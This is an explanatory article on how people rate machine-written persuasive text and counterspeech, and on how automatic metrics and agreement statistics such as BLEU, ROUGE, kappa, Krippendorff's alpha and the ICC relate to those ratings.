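# Human ratings of machine-written persuasive text, and how well BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore match them

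## What is scored, and what it means for a metric to follow human ratings

Computer programs now write a good deal of text meant to change a reader's mind or behaviour. Most of these programs are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Researchers evaluate the output in two main ways. People can read the texts and score them on separate qualities, such as how well they read or how convincing they are. Or a program can apply a metric, an automatic score that usually measures how closely the text resembles another text. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, divides metrics into model-free ones, which need no trained model, and model-based ones, which use one. BLEU and ROUGE are model-free metrics that count shared words and runs of words. BERTScore is model-based and compares lists of numbers that represent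 words in their context.

The persuasive texts are of several kinds. A counter-argument argues against a stated opinion. Counterspeech, which some researchers call counter-narrative, is a reply meant to challenge or calm a hateful or toxic message. The two overlap, but some counter-arguments are unacceptable as counterspeech. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites one that answers a call for killing Jews by proposing to convert them to another religion instead. Advertisements and sales talk are commercial persuasive texts. Persuasive dialogue runs over several turns. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), a language model has up to ten turns to persuade a possible donor, played by a second language model, to donate.

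### The qualities people score

Raters usually score a persuasive text on some of the qualities below rather than giving it one overall mark. The example replies are invented, and all respond to the same post: "Cities should ban bicycles from main roads."

| Quality | What it covers | A reply that has it | What that reply lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How grammatical, natural and easy to read the text is, whatever its content | "The museum reopens on Tuesday with a fine new collection of clocks." | Relevance |
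| Adequacy | Whether the text does the job | "Ban is bad, bike people then all go in car and road more full." | Fluency |
| Informativeness | How much specific, useful content it gives | "A road bike weighs about eight kilograms and has wheels roughly 70 centimetres across." | Adequacy |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses the message it responds to | "That is a harsh thing to propose for bicycles." | Informativeness |
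| Persuasiveness | How convincing it is, or would be to someone | "My daughter cycles to school on that road. Would you tell her to stop?" | Informativeness |

Published definitions differ slightly from these. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines fluency as the extent to which a text is "grammatical, natural and easy to understand". For relevance, *SAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of debates, requires a response to stay on topic and engage with the earlier arguments.

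Persuasiveness is the hardest of the five to define. *SAD* defines it as the presence of compelling arguments backed by reasoning or evidence. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), raters estimated whether a reply would bring the person who wrote a toxic message back in a more civil manner, and whether it would steer the wider conversation back to civility. For *ARGUS* (2026), three annotators ranked five arguments on the same proposition by overall preference. They described some of the lower-ranked arguments as "correct but rigid", meaning clear about how to act but not persuasive. All three studies measure perceived persuasiveness, which is a rater's judgement, rather than actual persuasion, which is a measured change in what readers believe, intend or do.

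The name of a quality is weak evidence of what a study scored. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers on text generation and found 204 names for what they judged to be 71 distinct qualities. Of 478 evaluations, 279 came with no definition of the quality scored. One name can also cover several qualities. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers that all report "fluency". One gives no real definition, another defines it as grammatical correctness, and the third as correct grammar and logic. Belz and colleagues propose a standard list of 111 criteria that researchers can map their own onto. Until such a list is widely used, anyone comparing two fluency scores has to check the definitions first.

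### Two meanings of adequacy

Fluency and adequacy come from the evaluation of machine translation. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, trace both to a research programme of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency. In 1992 the programme used panels of professional translators, but it was hard to assemble them for a week and even harder to get them to agree. It replaced them with literate English speakers who did not need to know a foreign language. To rate adequacy, these evaluators were given a professional translation cut into fragments, mostly shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of the information in each fragment also appeared in the machine's version. To rate fluency, they judged whether each sentence of the output read like good English, without seeing the professional translation.

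Adequacy and fluency were scored separately because a translation can carry the content in bad English, or read well and get the content wrong. The 1994 scores partly fit this idea. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best French-to-English system got 0.786 for adequacy and only 0.554 for fluency. But it was also the best system on both measures, and later work found that raters struggle to keep the two apart. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reported that fluency and adequacy scores rose and fell together so closely that the distinction "might be false".

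Adequacy in this first sense means keeping the meaning of an original. The sense is still in use: *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists several wordings of adequacy, all of them about preserving the content of a source. A reply to a hateful message has no original whose meaning it should keep, so with persuasive text the word has come to mean suitability for the purpose. Cima and colleagues call counterspeech adequate when it suits the situation as an intervention, that is, when it appropriately addresses or challenges the harmful content. A near relative is "suitableness", which Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, describe as whether someone could post the reply without editing it. (Informativeness has drifted too. In the 1994 programme it was a comprehension test, scored by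 how many of six questions about the passage a reader got right.)

The shift matters a great deal for automatic scores because most of them compare the generated text with a reference text, usually written by a person. In translation, the reference is a professional's version of the same sentence, and a good machine translation should share much of its content. Even in translation, though, the comparison can mislead. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives the example of a French sentence about a favourite fruit. One English translation matches the reference except for a single word, which changes "most loved" to "most expensive". Another shares far fewer words with the reference but is correct.

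The link is even weaker for persuasive text. Two replies to the same hateful message, one correcting a false statistic and one appealing to decency, may both be excellent yet share almost no words. The reference is only one of many good answers, so a low score may only mean that the system chose a different one. Some studies use no reference. Cima and colleagues computed ROUGE between each reply and the toxic message it answered to measure relevance, and between each reply and earlier posts by the same user to measure personalisation. A ROUGE score in a paper on persuasion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reply was compared with.

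### Correlation

To test whether a metric follows human ratings, researchers compute a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1, between the ratings and the metric's scores for the same texts. A value near +1 means that texts with higher ratings tend to get higher metric scores, 0 means there is no such tendency, and a value near −1 means that texts with higher ratings tend to get lower scores. Researchers commonly use three coefficients.

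Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots metric scores against ratings. For each text, take the distance of the metric score $x_i$ from the average metric score and the distance of the rating $y_i$ from the average rating, and multiply the two. The products are positive when both scores are above average or both below. Their sum, scaled to stay between −1 and +1, is the coefficient:

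$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Because it uses the actual distances, one extreme point can move it a long way.

Spearman's $\rho$ ignores the distances between scores. It replaces each score with its rank (best, second best and so on) and compares each text's rank under the metric with its rank under the human ratings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and there are $n$ texts without ties, then $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. A metric that puts the texts in the same order as the human ratings gets $\rho = 1$, however uneven the gaps between its scores.

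Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs. Take any two texts. If the metric and the raters agree on which is better, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree it is discordant. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.5 with no ties means that the metric orders three pairs in four the way people do.

Ties are frequent because a five-point scale has only five answers. Alali and colleagues compared 450 pairs of human-written replies, each pair responding to the same hateful message, and the experts' coherence scores were equal in 224 of them. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it pulls the simple $\tau$ towards zero. Many studies use a variant, $\tau_b$, which shrinks the denominator to make up for the ties. No variant helps when nearly every text gets the same rating. This may well happen with fluency, which Cima and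 colleagues left out of their study because current language models already write fluently and reliably.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on texts

Which correlation coefficient is used usually matters less than what counts as one data point. Item-level correlation treats each text as a point, while system-level correlation averages all of each system's scores and treats each system as a point. The two can give opposite results, as in this invented example, where three systems each reply to the same two messages and five people rate every reply.

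| System | Reply to | Average human rating (1–5) | Metric score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | message 1 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| A | message 2 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| B | message 1 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| B | message 2 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| C | message 1 | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| C | message 2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| **A** | average | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| **B** | average | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| **C** | average | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The average metric scores put A, B and C in the same order as the average human ratings, with A highest and C lowest. Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are therefore both exactly 1, and Pearson's $r$ is above 0.99.

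Compared individually, the six replies form 15 pairs, of which 5 are concordant and 10 discordant, so $\tau = (5-10)/15 = -0.33$. Spearman's $\rho$ is −0.49 and Pearson's $r$ is −0.22. The reply that people rated highest has the lowest metric score. Choosing the better of two replies by this metric would be less accurate than tossing a coin.

System A has a high average because one reply got a lucky 0.50. Real studies average over many more texts, so ranking systems correctly usually depends less on luck. Suppose a metric score is a weak signal of quality plus a large random error. Averaging over 100 replies cuts the typical error to a tenth and keeps the signal, so a metric that is nearly useless on single texts can still rank systems correctly. This justifies using the metric to compare systems, but not to filter individual replies before they are sent.

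Another weakness of system-level figures is that they rest on very few points. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that scored them at random would get the order exactly right one time in six. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined this problem on six datasets of translations, summaries, stories and similar texts, with between 5 and 16 systems each. They split the inputs at random into two halves, ranked 32 metrics by their correlation with human scores on each half, and compared the two rankings. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.49 when they used system-level Spearman correlations, and 0.77 when they used Pearson correlations over all texts pooled together. So a claim that one metric beats another at system level may well not hold on a new set of inputs.

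Item-level correlation can be computed in several ways. Researchers can pool all texts, as above; compare the systems' replies to each message separately and average the results, which gives a $\tau$ of −0.67 in the invented table; or compare each system's replies with one another and average those results, which gives −1. Gao and colleagues use "item level" only for the last of these, which is narrower than the common usage, and they found that switching between such versions changes which metrics rank highest. Researchers do not always state which version they used. On counterspeech, for example, Alali and colleagues point out that one strong published correlation between an automatic judge and human preferences was for the ranking of systems and does not show how well the two agree on individual replies.

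### Why the question matters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Sai and colleagues point out that a developer who waited a few days for ratings after every small change to a model would make very little progress. In work on hate speech, raters must also read the hateful messages. Overlap scores take seconds to compute, and they have stayed popular despite many studies showing that they agree poorly with human judgement. Sai and colleagues plotted the yearly citations of the early metrics against the dates of the main criticisms and saw no decline.

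Automatic metrics can also influence which texts people rate. Cima and colleagues built 36 versions of a counterspeech generator and had each reply to 128 toxic comments. They then ranked the versions on seven automatic indicators, four of them based on ROUGE. They selected the best and worst version in each of three groups, including the worst to check the indicators against people's judgements, and added the unmodified model as a baseline. For each of these seven versions, they chose the 20 replies whose indicator scores were most typical, so people rated only 140 of the 4,608 replies.

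## How raters are asked to score persuasive text

Anyone who collects human ratings has to choose which qualities to score, word the questions, pick a scale, find raters, and decide how many texts each rater reads and what they see beside each one. Researchers differ widely on each of these choices.

### Which qualities to score

Hua and Wang (2018), in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, built a program that argues against posts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The program searched Wikipedia for relevant sentences, wrote a list of talking points, and then wrote an argument. Three trained judges, all fluent in English, read replies to 30 randomly chosen posts in shuffled order and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, informativeness and relevance. The replies came from the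 program, from a simpler neural network that learned from the same forum but had no Wikipedia text, and from a method that just strung together the retrieved Wikipedia sentences.

| Reply | Grammaticality | Informativeness | Relevance | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences alone | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.83 |
| Simpler network | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.97 |
| New program | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.97 |

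The new program scored higher than the simpler network on informativeness and relevance but lower on grammaticality. The last column is a plain average, which Hua and Wang did not report. The two programs have the same average, so a single overall mark could have hidden these differences.

They failed in different ways, though. More than 75% of the simpler network's replies contained at least one stock phrase from a list of 29, such as "I don't think so", against 16.2% for the new program. Those phrases are perfectly grammatical and tell the reader nothing. The new program used words that had something to do with the topic, but its sentences often made no sense. In reply to a post that called it morally wrong to vote for either Clinton or Trump, it wrote: "You've already sent Trump's right to vote." A developer would fix these two faults in quite different ways, and only separate scores tell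 them apart. (Both programs predate large language models, which rarely write sentences that bad.)

Hua, Hu and Wang (2019), in *Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization*, found the same trade-off with a newer program. Its replies were longer, and the judges scored them slightly lower than a simpler program's for grammar (4.59 against 4.83) but higher for appropriateness (2.97 against 2.67). This time the three judges also ranked all five replies to each post by overall quality. One came from a Reddit user and another was a passage from Wikipedia or a newspaper. The Reddit user's reply came first in about 76% of the rankings and the new program's in 3.3%. An overall ranking is a useful addition because it captures what the separate scores leave out.

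Neither study asked about persuasiveness, but *Argue with Me Tersely* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) did. Its five judges scored one-sentence counter-arguments from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, appropriateness, content richness, logic and persuasiveness. In *SAD*, the 2026 dataset of debates, five graduate students scored replies on smoothness (the paper's word for fluency), coherence, relevance and persuasiveness. Scoring more qualities adds information only if raters can tell them apart. A reader who finds an argument illogical will rarely find it persuasive, so the scores for logic and persuasiveness may largely overlap.

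### How the questions are worded

Relevance is harder to define than it looks, because a reply can be on topic and still take the wrong side. Researchers have handled this in different ways. Hua and Wang's definition covered both topic and stance, so a low score could mean that the reply was off topic or that it agreed with the post it was supposed to argue against.

Hua and colleagues renamed the quality "appropriateness" a year later. Because they expected it to be ambiguous, they described all five levels and gave a sample reply for each. A reply scores 1 if it is irrelevant, and 5 if it is relevant, takes the opposing side, and has no logical contradictions or unnatural repetition. This is far more guidance than most raters get, but the descriptions of levels 2 and 3 overlap. Both include relevant replies with an unclear stance, so two careful judges could follow the instructions and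 still give the same reply different scores.

Lin and colleagues based their questions on that study and kept the word "appropriateness", but they defined it only as being suitable in context. In *SAD*, the human raters scored relevance as whether a reply was relevant to the debate topic, so a reply that argued for the wrong side could get full marks. The stricter definition given earlier, which also includes engagement with previous arguments, was for GPT-4.1, the language model the researchers used as a second judge. The human and model relevance scores therefore measure slightly different things. Howcroft and colleagues found this problem throughout research on text generation.

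### Persuasive to whom

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) sorts nine ways of testing how well language models persuade by what the score represents. In five, the score represents a change in belief. In two, it represents an action by the other party, such as making a payment. In the other two, it represents the argument itself, with nobody there to be persuaded. Human ratings of finished text are usually of this last kind, but researchers often word the question as if it measured belief or action.

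The most direct approach is to ask the people the text is meant to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked with a program that tried to change their eating habits, then rated its persuasiveness and naturalness from 1 to 5. These raters had experienced a real attempt to persuade them, but their ratings are still opinions about the program. The researchers measured attitude change separately, with questions before and after the conversation.

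Even those questions did not quite match, because participants reported beforehand how often they ate three meals a day, and afterwards how often they would like to. Someone who already wished to eat more regularly would therefore show a "change" without having been persuaded. This matters less when comparing two versions of the program, since both have the same bias.

Lin and colleagues defined persuasiveness as the extent to which the text persuades readers. A judge can't tell from this definition whether to report their own reaction or guess at other people's. The difference is large for a judge who already agrees with the counter-argument. They have no opinion to change, so if they reported their own reaction honestly, they would answer "not at all", however good the text.

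Most studies avoid this by asking raters, in effect, to predict how a text would affect someone else. In *SAD*, raters judged whether an argument "effectively influences the audience's beliefs or attitudes". Cima and colleagues asked the same kind of question about counterspeech. Raters can then score texts on topics where they have no stake, but their scores are only as good as their knowledge of the audience. The wording of the question can also easily overstate what the scores measure. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) had raters compare texts on persuasiveness, defined as a text's "actual ability to persuade and change intentions, attitudes, or behaviors". But the 25 raters, mostly graduate students in AI, read the texts and chose between them, so their choices were guesses about that ability.

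A judge can also score a text on how well it argues a position in a debate, regardless of whether it convinces anyone. The *SAD* researchers told GPT-4.1 that a persuasive reply had to advance its position in the debate as well as make compelling arguments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) separates this sense of persuasiveness from the everyday one. It ranked 22 speakers once by a formal theory of argument, which determines who won on logical grounds, and once by crowd workers' choices of who was more persuasive. A score for debating strength can show that an argument answers the other side and gives reasons, but it provides little evidence about the effect on readers, who may lose an argument and keep their opinion.

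The least demanding question to ask raters is whether a text tries to persuade. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) deliberately asked this, telling raters to look for persuasive language, such as emotional appeals, exaggeration and slogans, and to disregard whether it worked on them. This makes the task clearer, but a high score then reflects the text's style, not its effect on readers. When Pauli and colleagues told a language model to paraphrase texts as a tabloid journalist, its versions scored as much more persuasive than when it wrote as a journalist for a scientific magazine. That result is believable as a difference in tone, but it isn't evidence that tabloids change more minds.

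### The scale

Researchers most often use a five-point Likert scale, but the number of points matters less than whether raters know what each point means. *SAD* gave raters a three-point scale with a description of each point. For smoothness, a reply scored 1 if it was not fluent and had grammatical errors, 2 if it was generally fluent and correct, and 3 if it was highly fluent. Short scales are easy to explain, but good texts tend to score near the top. The best version of the debate model averaged 2.24 for persuasiveness and 2.74 for smoothness, which leaves little room to show that a later model is smoother.

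*A Thousand Faces* (2026) used full statements instead of one-word labels. Its raters read dialogues in which a language model plays the person being persuaded, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they endorsed six statements about that character. One statement was that the rater could identify "specific personal reasons for the persuadee's current stance" in the dialogue. A rater can check such a statement against the text much more easily than a single word like "realistic" or "persuasive". The same approach would suit persuasive texts, because "the reply answers the main reason given in the post" is easier to judge consistently than "relevance: 1 to 5".

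Raters can also score a text relative to another. In *Prompt, Condition, and Generate* (Christensen, Yadav and Belongie, 2023), they compared machine-written claims on controversial topics with the original posts that inspired them. The persuasiveness scale ran from 1 (less persuasive than the original) to 3 (more persuasive), and the argument quality scale ran from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (notably improved). A persuasiveness score of 2 therefore means the claim was as persuasive as the original, whereas a 2 in *SAD* is the middle of an absolute scale, so the two scores are not comparable. Averaging the study's persuasiveness and argument quality scores would not make sense either, since one scale has three points and the other five.

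Scores do not carry over well between studies, even when they use the same scale. Hua and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 program for their 2019 study and had new judges score its replies to new posts. Its grammaticality score was 3.86, compared with 2.5 the year before. Part of the gap may come from the rebuilding, different training data or the choice of posts. Still, a difference of 1.36 on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart is larger than most of the differences between systems that such studies report. A rating can be interpreted only by comparing it with the ratings that the same judges gave other texts in the same session.

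### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

If scores mean something only in comparison, researchers can ask raters to compare texts directly. Pauli and colleagues took short passages from news articles, tweets, presidential debates, Reddit discussions and appeals for charity, and had language models rewrite each one to sound either more or less persuasive. Raters saw the original and the rewrite, picked the one with more persuasive language, and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted their hunch even when the texts were close. The answers form a six-point scale from −3 to 3 with no zero.

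Three raters judged each of the 2,697 pairs, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. (Alpha is a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

Pauli and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to say which of two texts is more persuasive than to agree on an absolute scale. This is plausible, because a rater comparing two texts does not need to remember what earned a 3 an hour ago, and it no longer matters if one rater is stricter than another. But the study did not include an absolute version of the same task, so it does not show how much the comparison format helped.

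Other features of the design also raised agreement. Each pair consisted of a text and a version that a model had deliberately made more or less persuasive, so there was usually a real difference to find. Pauli and colleagues also replaced 15.9% of the annotations because a rater had failed the attention checks or agreed too little with the others in the batch. The result was much worse for the material most like counter-arguments, which was replies from Change My View. When models had been told to make these replies more persuasive, the raters' majority choice matched the intended direction no better than chance.

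The crowd workers in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* also chose between pairs. Their agreement on persuasiveness was low (alpha = 0.188), but their overall ranking of speakers was stable. Pairwise comparison can therefore produce a reliable ranking from many choices even when raters often disagree on individual ones.

Comparing texts also has drawbacks, the most serious being that the winner may still be poor. Lin and colleagues' judges picked their system's sentence as the best in 62% of cases, against 27% and 10% for two other systems. All three were language models of the same modest size, and the judges saw no human-written sentence. The 2019 study by Hua and colleagues did include a human-written text, and judges ranked it first about three times in four. Without a human text or some other fixed reference, a win rate shows only how the systems compare with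 each other.

The number of judgements also grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair of $n$ systems on one input takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, which is 10 for five systems and 231 for 22. The 2019 study and *ARGUS* instead had people rank all the texts at once. One ranking of five texts contains all 10 comparisons, but the rater has to keep five texts in mind.

The average of several raters' scores can be ambiguous when it is near zero, as Pauli and colleagues point out. If three raters score a pair of texts 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33 and they all agree that the texts are close. Scores of 3, 1 and −3 also average 0.33, but two of the raters strongly disagree. Publishing the individual scores with the average resolves the ambiguity.

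### Who rates, how many texts, and what they see

The table sets out who did the rating in the studies above and how much they read.

| Study | Raters | Texts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Wang | 3 fluent English speakers | Replies to 30 posts | 1–5 |
| Hua and colleagues | 3 native or proficient English speakers | 5 replies to each of 40 posts | 1–5, then a ranking |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 judges | Not reported | 1–5, and choice of the best |
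| Christensen and colleagues | 2 crowd workers | 10 per program and topic | 1–3 or 1–5 |
| Pauli and colleagues | 18 crowd workers, 3 per pair | 2,697 pairs | Choice, with strength |
| *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* | 25 people, mostly AI graduate students | Pairs from four methods | Choice |
| *SAD* | 5 graduate students with debating experience | 100 examples | 1–3 |
| *ARGUS* | 3 annotators | 5 arguments on each of 30 propositions | Ranking, ties allowed |
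| *A Thousand Faces* | 3 computer science graduate students | 400 dialogues each | 1–7 |

Few of these raters resemble the people the texts are meant to persuade. Experienced debaters may well value structure and evidence more than most readers do. Graduate students in AI know how such texts are made and are probably harder to impress. Most of the annotators for *SAD* came from East Asia, while the debates came from an English-language forum with many threads about American politics. The ratings can still be useful for comparing systems, but these differences weaken any prediction about a general audience.

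A large dataset can depend on very few raters. Pauli and colleagues split their pairs into about 30 batches of 90. Eighteen people rated them, and one person completed 24 batches, or about four pairs in five.

Researchers can prepare and check their raters. Hua and colleagues gave each judge three practice posts and left those scores out of the results. Pauli and colleagues required a degree in the arts or humanities and gave each rater four rehearsal pairs with feedback. In *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023), an evaluator labelled the kind of reasoning in 30 arguments that already had labels before approving labels for 200 arguments. The evaluator's labels matched the existing ones in 53.3% of cases, which gives readers some basis for judging how far to trust the approvals. Saha and Srihari took the match rate as a sign of how hard the task is, and they thought some of the evaluator's labels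 were better than the existing ones.

What raters see alongside a text also affects its score. Hua and Wang showed the original post, which raters need to judge relevance. Pauli and colleagues showed two passages of 75 to 300 characters with no context. That is reasonable for judging tone, but raters could not judge from it whether a reply answers the post it responds to. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, participants rated the whole conversation and each utterance, so the researchers could see where in the conversation an impression formed.

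Raters should not know which system wrote a text, and several of the studies state that they hid this or shuffled the texts. *ARGUS* also used the same underlying model, GPT-5-mini, for all five methods, so that raters would not be comparing a strong model with a weak one. It asked raters for a short written reason with each ranking. These reasons showed that annotators disliked rigid arguments and liked analogies and vivid narration, which scores from 1 to 5 would not have revealed.

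### When one quality colours another

Separate scores are useful only if raters judge each quality independently. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for cases where a good impression on one point raises the scores on all the others. A fluent text may seem better informed than it is, and a confident one more convincing. Callison-Burch and colleagues saw something like this in translation, where fluency and adequacy scores rose and fell almost together.

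The human ratings in *SAD* show a similar pattern. The researchers tested eight versions of a debating program: two models, each with and without extra training, and each with and without instructions on argument strategy. Ranking the eight by smoothness gives the same order as ranking them by persuasiveness, apart from one tie in persuasiveness. Rankings by relevance and coherence match slightly less well, and each puts two pairs of versions in the opposite order. Smoothness, the quality least related to the strength of an argument, therefore appears to predict persuasiveness best, even though the researchers had told the raters to score each quality independently.

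This is only suggestive, because there are just eight averages and the extra training, which used the forum's best-liked replies as examples, could have improved fluency and persuasiveness together. Other results suggest that raters can score different qualities separately. Hua and Wang's judges scored the simpler network higher for grammar but lower for content. In Christensen and colleagues' study, the language model BLOOM tied for the top fluency score on one dataset and had the highest score for argument quality but the lowest for persuasiveness. However, the two raters agreed on BLOOM's persuasiveness slightly less than expected by chance, so that low score may be noise.

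Length probably also influences the ratings. Pauli and colleagues asked the models to keep their rewrites about as long as the originals because length might affect the raters, but the models did not fully comply. The difference in length between the two texts had a Spearman correlation of 0.388 with the raters' average score. This may be because longer texts impress raters, or because models add words when they add persuasion. When Pauli and colleagues dropped the length limit, a model they had trained on the ratings scored GPT-4's rewrites as even more persuasive.

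Crowd workers in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* judged confidence as well as persuasiveness. Their agreement on which speaker sounded more confident was hardly better than chance (alpha = 0.04), so their ratings cannot show whether confidence makes a speaker more persuasive.

Some overlap between scores comes from the wording of the questions. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* asked raters to judge logical coherence partly by whether the arguments were "persuasive", and emotional resonance by whether it made the text more persuasive. Raters who followed these definitions had to consider persuasiveness in all three scores. Hua and colleagues created a smaller overlap by counting unnatural repetition, a fault of style, as part of appropriateness.

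The easiest remedy is to rewrite such definitions. Researchers can also tell raters what to ignore, as Pauli and colleagues did when they told raters not to base their preference on spelling and grammar mistakes, though they did not test whether the instruction worked. A stronger measure is to have different people score different qualities, so that one rater's overall impression of a text cannot affect several scores. This needs more raters, which is probably why none of these studies did it.

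An experiment could measure the spill-over directly by adding grammatical errors to a copy of an argument and giving the two versions to different raters. If the copy scored lower on informativeness, the errors would have to be the cause, because the content is the same. Researchers could also test a copy with more confident wording but no new reasons, or one padded to twice the length. These two tests matter more for current models, which make few grammatical errors but differ a good deal in tone and length.

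## How far raters agree, and what a few raters can establish

Two people who answer the same question about the same reply often give it different scores. Researchers use one of several agreement coefficients to summarise how often this happens. On the same ratings, one coefficient can indicate excellent agreement while another is close to zero.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same answer. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, advise researchers to report it alongside any other measures they compute because it is easy to understand. But raters also agree by chance, and they do so very often when most texts get the same answer.

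Suppose two raters each label 100 texts as persuasive or not. Both say yes to 80 texts and no to 2, and they split on the other 18, nine in each direction. Their raw agreement is 82%, but each rater said yes to 89 texts. If they had assigned their 89 yeses and 11 noes at random, both would have said yes to about 79% of the texts (0.89 × 0.89) and no to about 1% (0.11 × 0.11), so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance.

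Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get beyond that. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.820-0.804}{1-0.804}\approx 0.08$$

Kappa has the same scale as the alpha scores in the previous section, so 0.08 is barely better than chance. If the raters had agreed on yes for 41 texts and on no for another 41, and disagreed on 18 as before, raw agreement would still be 82% but kappa would be 0.64.

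With a kappa of 0.08, these labels are too unreliable to pick out the weak texts. Of the 20 texts that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 2. The low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, since nearly all the texts may really be persuasive.

Kappa also accounts for the number of possible answers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how 284 papers on text generation report their human ratings, and first checked whether their helpers read papers the way the two lead reviewers did. The helpers agreed with the leads on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of single-answer multiple-choice questions. Kappa was nearly the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52, because chance agreement is less likely when there are more answers to choose from.

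### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who both label every text, and in its basic form it treats 4 against 5 as just as bad a clash as 1 against 5. Many rating studies do not fit this. They use ordered scales, and each crowd worker may see only some of the texts. Krippendorff's alpha copes with both:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings taken at random from the whole study. The researcher chooses the measure of distance, for example the squared difference in points. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as two ratings taken at random. For the 100 texts above, if any mismatch counts as a distance of 1, alpha is 0.09, almost the same as kappa.

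The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is meant for numerical ratings. It splits the variation in the ratings into variation between texts ($\sigma^2_T$) and everything else ($\sigma^2_E$), and gives the share that belongs to the texts:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1)=\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_E}$$

Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that the ICC is equivalent to a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement between raters by the square of its size.

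| Coefficient | Suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look at any set of labels | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two fixed raters, or two distinct groups, sorting texts into categories | Basic form ignores how near a miss was |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of interchangeable raters, ordered scales, missing ratings | Usually describes single ratings, not the average |
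| ICC | Numerical ratings that the researcher will average | Not suited to labels without an order |

Kappa, alpha and the ICC all fall when the texts are nearly alike, as they often are in fluency, so a low alpha for fluency may be due entirely to the similarity of the texts.

### How much averaging helps

Studies almost always work with the average of several raters, which is more dependable than any one rater's score. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the size of the improvement. If $R_1$ is the reliability of a single rater, such as the ICC above, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

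$$R_k=\frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)\,R_1}$$

Reliability here means how closely the averages from one panel would match those from another panel of the same size.

| Raters | $R_k$ if $R_1$ = 0.2 | $R_k$ if $R_1$ = 0.4 | $R_k$ if $R_1$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

An alpha of 0.2 is a realistic starting value for agreement on persuasiveness. The crowd workers in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* had an alpha close to that, and those who judged Cima and colleagues' counterspeech had one near zero, though Pauli and colleagues' raters agreed much more. At 0.2, the average ratings from two panels of three, a very common size, would match only loosely, and it takes sixteen raters for the average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

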